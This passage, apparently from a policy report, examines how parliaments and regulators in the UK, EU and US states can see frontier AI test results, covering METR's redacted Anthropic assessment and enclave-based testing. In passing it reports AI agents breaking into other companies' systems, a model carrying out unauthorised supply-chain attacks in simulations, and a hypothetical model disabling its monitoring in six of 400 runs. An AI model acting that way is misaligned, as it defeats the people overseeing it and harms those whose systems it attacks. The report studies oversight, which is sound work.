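After Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Narayan answered on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

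Parallel Parliament republished two questions about xAI's model Grok that got nearly the same reply. The one in *Grok* (2026) was whether AISI had assessed the model for harms before launch, and the other was what information the department held on AISI's assessment. Narayan did not confirm or deny that there was an assessment, so any such assessment remained close to a deep secret for Parliament.

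Ministers were more forthcoming about Anthropic. Narayan told the Commons on 20 May that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, and named Mythos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. Anthropic had already made the British testing public, so the government was no longer keeping it secret for the company. A company's choice to publicise a test can therefore determine what a minister tells Parliament about it.

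Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the Lords exchange in full. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but answered that the government had advised companies and would continue to support regulators in each sector. Later in the debate, the minister said that AISI "publishes its findings". AISI does publish some findings, but its policy commits it to publishing only a selection.

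The Commons science committee returned to the question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was that developers tested their models rigorously enough before release. Narayan could answer both questions without naming a model, which makes it harder to avoid them by citing confidentiality.

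### Whether developers influence what is published

AISI's need for companies' goodwill could also affect what it writes in the reports it does publish, even if no company makes a threat. AISI's staff know that a company can refuse the next test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

AISI's record in autumn 2026 is evidence against strong influence by AI companies, because it was twice willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it wanted. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI still gave it early access to GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks later. In October, AISI also published its analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour, after Anthropic had withheld the next version.

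Outsiders can see only the findings that AISI published, so these examples cannot show whether a developer ever persuaded it to drop a result or soften a sentence. The December report is also a weak test of AISI's independence, because it agreed with a rating that OpenAI had already announced. That rating, "Critical", is a warning, but customers can also take it as a sign that the model is exceptionally capable. A better test would be how AISI responds when it thinks a developer has rated a model too low.

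To find out whether developers influenced AISI's published reports, reviewers inside government could compare the reports with earlier drafts and read AISI's correspondence with the companies. The National Audit Office could do this for a sample of tests without publishing any dangerous details. AISI could also tell ordinary readers in each report whether the developer saw a draft and what changes it requested.

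*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American systems for auditing industries such as aviation and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Based on this pattern, the paper recommends that public bodies run the most sensitive AI tests themselves and that regulators guarantee their access, though it did not measure which systems worked best. AISI already runs such tests. If its access were guaranteed, a company that objected to a report could no longer respond by withholding its next model.

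## Reports that developers must file by law in the European Union and American states

The European Union legally requires developers to provide some of this access. They must document how they tested their most advanced models, and officials can demand the results or test a model themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws that require regular reports on certain risks. Under these laws, a company cannot stop cooperating because it dislikes an official's questions, as it could in Britain. But most of what officials receive is confidential, so legislators may know little more than they would under a voluntary arrangement.

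### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities or wide use could lead to large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the companies that supply these models.

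Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation includes a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. Article 55 also requires companies to test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks that companies must address include weapons-related incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

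When the AI Office requests information from companies, it has to know what to ask for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, partly solves this problem. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to send the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" by the time they put a new model on the European market, or up to 15 working days later if they send an interim report first.

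The report describes the model's architecture, its abilities and how the company expects people to use it. It explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. It also covers how the company identified and tested each risk, which safeguards it adopted and what outside evaluators found. If no outsider evaluated the model, the company has to justify this.

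For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. These samples could expose the flaw in the first version of the invented virus test, where the company counted 30 refusals among 200 problems as failures. Five random samples would include at least one refusal about 56 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 20 would include at least one about 97 per cent of the time.

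Signatories may black out parts of the report only if national security law requires it. They attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If the NSA tested an American developer's model against its classified benchmark, American law could prevent the developer from sending the result to the AI Office. A non-disclosure agreement with CAISI could have a similar effect on an unclassified result. The AI Office would then lack access to part of the evidence, much as the German committee lacked access to the American search terms.

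The public gets much less information, because signatories publish only a summarised version of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also leave out sensitive commercial information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the model reports. Meta did not sign, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

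### Requests for information and official tests

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine those providers until 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can now require a company to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

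Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when a company's answers are not enough. The Commission can demand access through the interface that customers use or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.

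The Commission can also order a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On paper, the AI Office and the Commission therefore have the power to see, check, question and act, which no other testing body described so far has.

The AI Office has used its power to request information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training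 data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may mislead. Nobody has to answer a simple request about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model, though a company that does answer can be fined for misleading officials. But Article 91, which covers the models themselves, requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for.

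If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office could conduct an evaluation, but its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. Its members can also ask the Commission to request information from a company on their behalf.

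Unlike AISI, the AI Office does not need companies' goodwill to get access, but using its powers risks political backlash. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it does, because the Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests.

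### Article 78 and public access

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, along with investigations, public and national security, and classified information. Officials may request only what they strictly need and must delete data once they no longer need it for the original purpose. These limits reduce the damage from a leak, but an auditor two years later may find that the raw test results are gone.

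Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with national authorities and with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. It contains no similar provision for the European Parliament, so these foreign regulators have a clearer route to a model report under the article than members of the Parliament do.

The EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, remains in force alongside Article 78. Any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document, and the Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

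If a journalist asked for a model report, the passages on weapons tests would probably fall under the exception for public security, where no public interest can outweigh the harm. The description of the model's architecture would fall under the exception for commercial interests. While an investigation was open, the Commission could try to withhold nearly everything else to protect the investigation. EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing the file of a competition investigation would do harm, without examining each document. They could extend that presumption to the AI Office's files, and the journalist would then have to show why it should not apply to a particular document.

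### What Parliament, the courts and the Ombudsman can obtain

Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, which must reply but can do so in general terms. A 2010 agreement with the Commission set out how Parliament could receive confidential documents, for example in a secure reading room or with limits on who could read them. Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry, but the committee cannot force the Commission to hand over a document that it withholds on grounds of secrecy or security. Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds majority, but this is not a practical way to obtain a test result.

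The contracts for Covid-19 vaccines show how this can work when the secrets belong to companies. In January 2021, the Commission let members read a redacted version of its contract with the German manufacturer CureVac in a reading room. Several Green members later sued for wider public access to the vaccine contracts. In July 2024, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not adequately justified some of its redactions, including those in clauses on who would pay if a vaccine caused harm. The Commission appealed. The purchases were already years old by the time of the ruling, and several generations of AI models would be released during a delay of that length.

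Judges can see more than members of Parliament can. In a dispute over access, the General Court can order the Commission to produce the document, and the judges can read it without showing it to the person who requested it. If a company challenges a fine, the judges can examine the evidence behind it and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But if the AI Office reviews an alarming result and does nothing, the company has no decision to challenge, and few others would have standing to sue.

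The European Ombudsman can investigate poor administration by EU institutions without waiting for a lawsuit. The institutions must provide any information the Ombudsman requests, subject to special rules for classified material. The Ombudsman could check whether the AI Office followed up an incomplete model report or rejected a request for documents too readily. The Ombudsman cannot publish confidential documents or order the AI Office to do anything, but can report to Parliament, whose members could then learn that something had gone wrong without seeing the test result.

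### Does the Act cut overseers off?

Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada criticised the draft Act on these grounds in *Reclaiming transparency* (2023). They argued that AI systems are hard to scrutinise partly because companies and public authorities choose to withhold information and the law protects that choice. In their view, the draft treated transparency largely as a matter of giving technical information to regulators and to businesses that use AI. They argued that this would leave courts, parliaments and other bodies that hold power to account, as well as the people affected, without the information they needed.

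In the first months of enforcement under the AI Act, the Commission has kept the recipients of its safety requests confidential, and no rule requires that Parliament receive model reports. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, and insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. A virologist who reads a published summary and suspects that a test was flawed can use neither channel, though she could still write to the AI Office.

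An earlier case about an AI system also supports the argument. In 2018, the German politician Patrick Breyer sought documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an automated lie detector for travellers. In 2021, the General Court ordered that part of the refusal be reconsidered, but accepted that details of the project consortium's technology could be withheld to protect its commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. Breyer had become a member of the European Parliament before either ruling, but the public access law gave him no more rights than any other applicant.

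"Cut off" is too strong a description of the final Act. Article 78 preserves the Ombudsman's and the courts' own rights to information, and Parliament can negotiate access, as it did with the vaccine contracts. The AI Office is itself an accountability body in Bovens's sense, since it can question companies and impose consequences. It also has more information than any European authority had before the Act. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada wrote before legislators had settled the rules for general-purpose models, which created many of these powers.

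A stronger criticism is that overseers outside the AI Office must ask to see the reports, and the Act gives them little help in knowing when to ask. The Act requires the Commission to report to Parliament by August 2028, two years after enforcement began, on how well the AI Office is working. A confidential list of the models reviewed, with a sentence on what officials did about each, would help a parliamentary committee decide what to ask about much earlier. The list would contain no weapons details and few trade secrets.

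### Quarterly summaries in three American states

Under California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public authorities check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The California Legislature put the approach into law with *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

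When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the redacted information for five years but does not have to send it to the state. State officials therefore start with the same documents about a released model as the public.

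The confidential reports cover "internal use", meaning use of a model by a company's own staff and systems, often before its release. A model that writes the company's code or runs its experiments could do damage even if no customer had access to it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
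|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| **Other schedule for summaries** | Developer sets it, if reasonable | Needs the office's agreement | Needs the agency's agreement |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Public records law** | Summaries and incident reports exempt | Exempt, but with a doubtful cross-reference | Summaries and incident reports exempt |
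| **What the agency may send the legislature** | Incident and employee reports | Incident reports and summaries, if "governmental entities" include the legislature | Incident reports |
| **Annual report** | Incidents only, from January 2027 | Incidents and anything relevant to model safety, from January 2028 | Incidents and anything relevant to model safety, from January 2029 |

California's secrecy was partly a concession to opponents of the bill. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), an earlier version would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of internal models. The sponsors replaced this with confidential summaries, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Legislature justified exempting the summaries from public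 records law by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but it does not explain why the summaries are missing from the list of documents that the agency may send to legislators.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January lets the new office share the summaries with other "governmental entities" and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. The annual report goes to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and to the senior members of the relevant committees.

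The same bill has an apparent drafting error. It exempts a report of internal risks filed under section 1421 from the public records law, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. Someone who requested a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it. The office would probably reply that the legislature's intention was clear. New York's records law separately protects trade secrets, but the argument might still win the release of a passage that contained none.

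From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law's requirements for safety plans and disclosure, not whether its model is dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says companies must prove that they comply with their own standards.

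The auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies. The state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions, and if officials ask for access, the law entitles them only to a redacted version.

California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a CAISI agreement counts as such a contract and forbids a company from sharing certain test results, the company could argue that it may leave them out of its summary. Congress could also override all three state laws, as some federal bills propose.

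### One summary's path through California

Suppose that in July 2026 a California developer begins using a new model to write the developer's software. The company's safety team sets up 400 trial runs that give the model an incentive to switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in six. Two members of the team want to stop using it. The managers add a second monitoring system and keep using the model. The company describes all this in a 90-page assessment, with transcripts of the six runs and a note of the disagreement.

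At the end of September, the company submits a three-page summary through the state's secure portal for these reports, provided on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In the summary, the company says that the model "occasionally" interfered with monitoring in tests and that new safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not list what a summary must contain. The company does not submit the transcripts, the figure of six in 400 or the two objections.

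The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law requires the office to review incident reports, but not the summaries. The law also does not give the office a right to demand the full assessment or test the model. An official can ask what "occasionally" means, but the company does not have to answer. The attorney general could sue and seek the documents in court if he suspected that the summary was misleading, but little in its three pages would make him suspicious.

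The law lets the office or the attorney general send the Legislature reports of incidents and reports from employees, but that permission does not cover the summary. A legislative committee could try to subpoena the summary, but it would first have to suspect that it contained something important, and might then have to argue with the office over whether legislators have a "need to know".

Cal OES's first annual report on AI is due on 1 January 2027. By law, it must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, Cal OES's entry in the state's register of reports owed to the Legislature, describes it the same way. The six runs do not count as an incident, because nobody was harmed and the model acted in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. Legislators will therefore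 not learn about the assessment from the annual report, even though the company and the office have both complied with the law.

If the model had instead deceived the company and evaded its monitoring during ordinary work, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it. The annual report would then include the case, but combined with others and without the company's name. The Legislature might learn that one model had deceived its developer without learning which model it was or whether the company was still using it.

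One of the two objectors could also write to the attorney general. The law protects employees who handle these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The attorney general may forward such a report to the Legislature. A legislator could therefore use the listed routes to read an employee's complaint about the assessment, but not the company's official summary of it.

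In New York, the office could forward the same summary to the attorney general or mention its main finding in the annual report, as long as it revealed no trade secrets and did not endanger security. The Illinois agency could also include the finding in its annual report. Both would still be relying on the company's three pages. Neither law requires officials to tell legislators about the six runs.

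California may soon collect more reports. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the law sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposed data would usually fall outside them. Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to recommend changes.

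The recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing at every stage from training to release, wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down a model in an emergency. Independent testers could find the six runs themselves, and a broader definition of an incident might add such behaviour to the annual report. None of the listed recommendations would let the Office of Emergency Services send its quarterly summaries to the Legislature, though changing the existing law to allow this would take only a few words.

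## Outside checks on evidence that stays secret

California officials who receive a three-page summary have to take the company's word for the evidence behind it, and the public never sees the summary. If the company allows it, an outside evaluator can read the underlying evidence and publish its conclusions. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

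### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow this progress. If AI models help build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has tested for them. METR could not answer these questions from a single model's score, so it needed several years of company records, including results for unreleased models.

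According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, which included benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount, amounts of code written, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information from METR.

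The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses put that ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that the ratio may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone who followed only the public models could not have reproduced METR's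 figure.

Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates of their own gains, up to twelvefold in informal polls. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

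### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR disclosed in the version published on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still free to state its broadest conclusions, to disclose that there were redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

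The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can see the ratio of 1.9 and its interval, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic cut most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. According to thezvi, it also cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR warned that progress could accelerate further partly because it had found no serious bottlenecks. A second opinion on that analysis would have been especially useful, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data came in.

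Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. If rapid progress is dangerous, the second reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because disclosure would harm the public as well as the company. It is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

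His argument is mainly about publication, and it is weaker as a reason to withhold material from a body that can keep it confidential. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, whose Commons committee had struggled to get a meeting with AISI, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing the same two reasons. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity does not rule out showing the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

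Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly about the bank ratings, but it was ruling on what a government owes its parliament. Anthropic has no such duty to the Commons. A committee of Congress would be in a stronger position because it could subpoena the report.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August, and Anthropic let it read the private version. Both versions addressed whether the company had reached a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development,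 so it mattered whether the true speedup was a little under or a little over twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording is consistent with that figure, but also with a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.2.

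METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to Cotra, Anthropic had written in its share filing, earlier in the week the review came out, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

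This finding would be easier to verify than the estimate of a twofold speed-up. A regulator or committee with both versions of the August report could compare the wording in an afternoon, without deciding what drives AI research.

### What a signed judgement is worth

A reader of the redacted assessment learns that capable people saw the evidence and found it persuasive. METR's history makes this more informative. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence was strong enough to change their minds. METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic in May, when it wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access again three months later.

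METR has some ties to companies and governments. Donations fund it, but it needs developers' permission to see their data. It also lists AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. These ties don't show that METR is biased, but readers should know about them.

White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This endorsement adds little, because Anthropic decided which evidence everyone else could see. Anthropic also has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress, since rapid progress may attract investors and alarm regulators.

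METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions matter more, because another competent team might have read the same files and reached a different conclusion. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report when she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold.

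Cotra had argued in September that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she objects that companies do not yet make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can vouch for a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants would apply roughly the same rules, but METR had no such rules to apply.

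A second evaluator could make up for some of this without making the evidence public. It would receive the same unredacted material and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, the public would learn something about the evidence as well as about METR. If they disagreed, the public would have reason to treat the figure of two with more caution.

### The terms of access

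How much readers can infer from a gap in a report depends on whether the evaluator has the right to disclose what the company cut. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Earlier, METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and found the redactions justified on balance. Without such statements, readers could not tell those minor redactions from the major ones of November.

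NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In October, Anthropic set out three levels of access for evaluators. The November assessment had its own, separate terms.

| | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication | Redactions |
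|---|---|---|---|
| **November assessment** | Internal data and interviews | METR, for its broadest conclusions | Anything not public; METR may disclose that they exist and whether they matter |
| **Level one** | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | No separate right to challenge them announced |
| **Level two** | More information | Evaluator | Evaluator may challenge them in public |
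| **Level three** | Roughly what an employee sees | Evaluator | Narrowly defined; evaluator may challenge them in public |

Six METR employees have level-three access, with company equipment and office space, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. METR has a right to challenge redactions and can tell the public that a particular cut hides something important. This gives Anthropic a reason to make fewer redactions, although a challenge does not restore the missing text.

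The right to publish without approval is more basic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, but it has only level-one access. If it found a serious flaw and Anthropic refused to approve publication, the public might not even learn that the two disagreed. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic chooses its evaluators at every level of access. It would lose that choice under the bills in Congress that would place government evaluators inside companies.

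### A secret test on a secret model

METR had to use human judgement to weigh interviews, surveys and records against each other. Checking a model's score on a fixed set of questions is a narrower task, and computers can help prove the score to people who aren't allowed to see the questions or the model. The agency wants to keep its questions secret from the developer, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret from the agency, so normally one has to trust the other.

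OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data its owners cannot share, ran a trial with AISI and Anthropic to avoid this. Anthropic supplied the model and AISI supplied a biology test. Both went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The procedure works like this:

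1. The two sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and reports a result. Each side reads the code to make sure that nothing else can leave the enclave.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes a "fingerprint" of the code, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character, and signs it with a key protected by the hardware. This step is called attestation.
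3. AISI and Anthropic each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code they approved.
4. If the fingerprints match, Anthropic sends the encrypted weights and AISI sends the encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key only to that enclave.
5. The program runs the test, and only the agreed result comes out.

The trial demonstrated the method but did not determine whether anyone could release a model. CAISI took up the same line of work in 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March to study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential for reasons including intellectual property and national security. The partners will use OpenMined's PySyft, software that lets researchers send a program to data held elsewhere and get back only an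 approved answer.

NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no participating developer or weapons test that CAISI plans to run this way, so it does not commit anyone to using an enclave before a release.

### What the enclave can prove

If the signed result also contains fingerprints of the weights and the questions, an overseer such as a legislative committee can confirm that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model, without seeing the weights or the questions. The committee would no longer have to take the company's word that the score was 55 per cent.

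It would still have to trust that the test was well designed. In the first version of the hypothetical virus test, the company counted 30 refusals as wrong answers. If both sides had approved that scoring rule, the enclave would have applied it and the chip would have signed the misleading score of 55 per cent. Attestation cannot show that the questions were hard enough, that the safeguards should have been off, or that 60 per cent was a sensible threshold.

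Keeping more of the test secret can make such mistakes harder to find. If only the score leaves the enclave, AISI cannot see that the model refused. If the full answers leave, AISI can spot the refusals, but anyone at Anthropic who reads the answers may be able to guess the questions. The program could report the number of refusals separately, if someone plans for this beforehand. An exercise in which virologists talk to a model for days is harder to run in an enclave, because they have to read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

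A fingerprint also identifies only the file that went into the enclave. With an open model, anyone can check that the weights match the fingerprint. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so they cannot tell whether the company is running the version that AISI tested, unless the company serves its model from attested hardware.

The hardware's protections can be broken. In 2025, security researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a cheap device to its memory and extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that let them forge attestations. Both sides therefore still have to trust, to some extent, the people who look after the machine.

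A program running in an enclave could have certified one part of METR's assessment, the ratio of 1.9, by calculating it from Anthropic's confidential scores and signing the result. It could not have determined whether AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the speed-up.

### Audit cards

Much of what an enclave leaves open could be stated in a page of plain text. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, whose survey found that evaluation reports rarely explain the testers' access or how they were chosen, propose an "audit card" for each evaluation. It records and justifies the context under six headings. A card for the virus test might contain the following:

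| Heading | Entry | What a reader could then ask |
|---|---|---|
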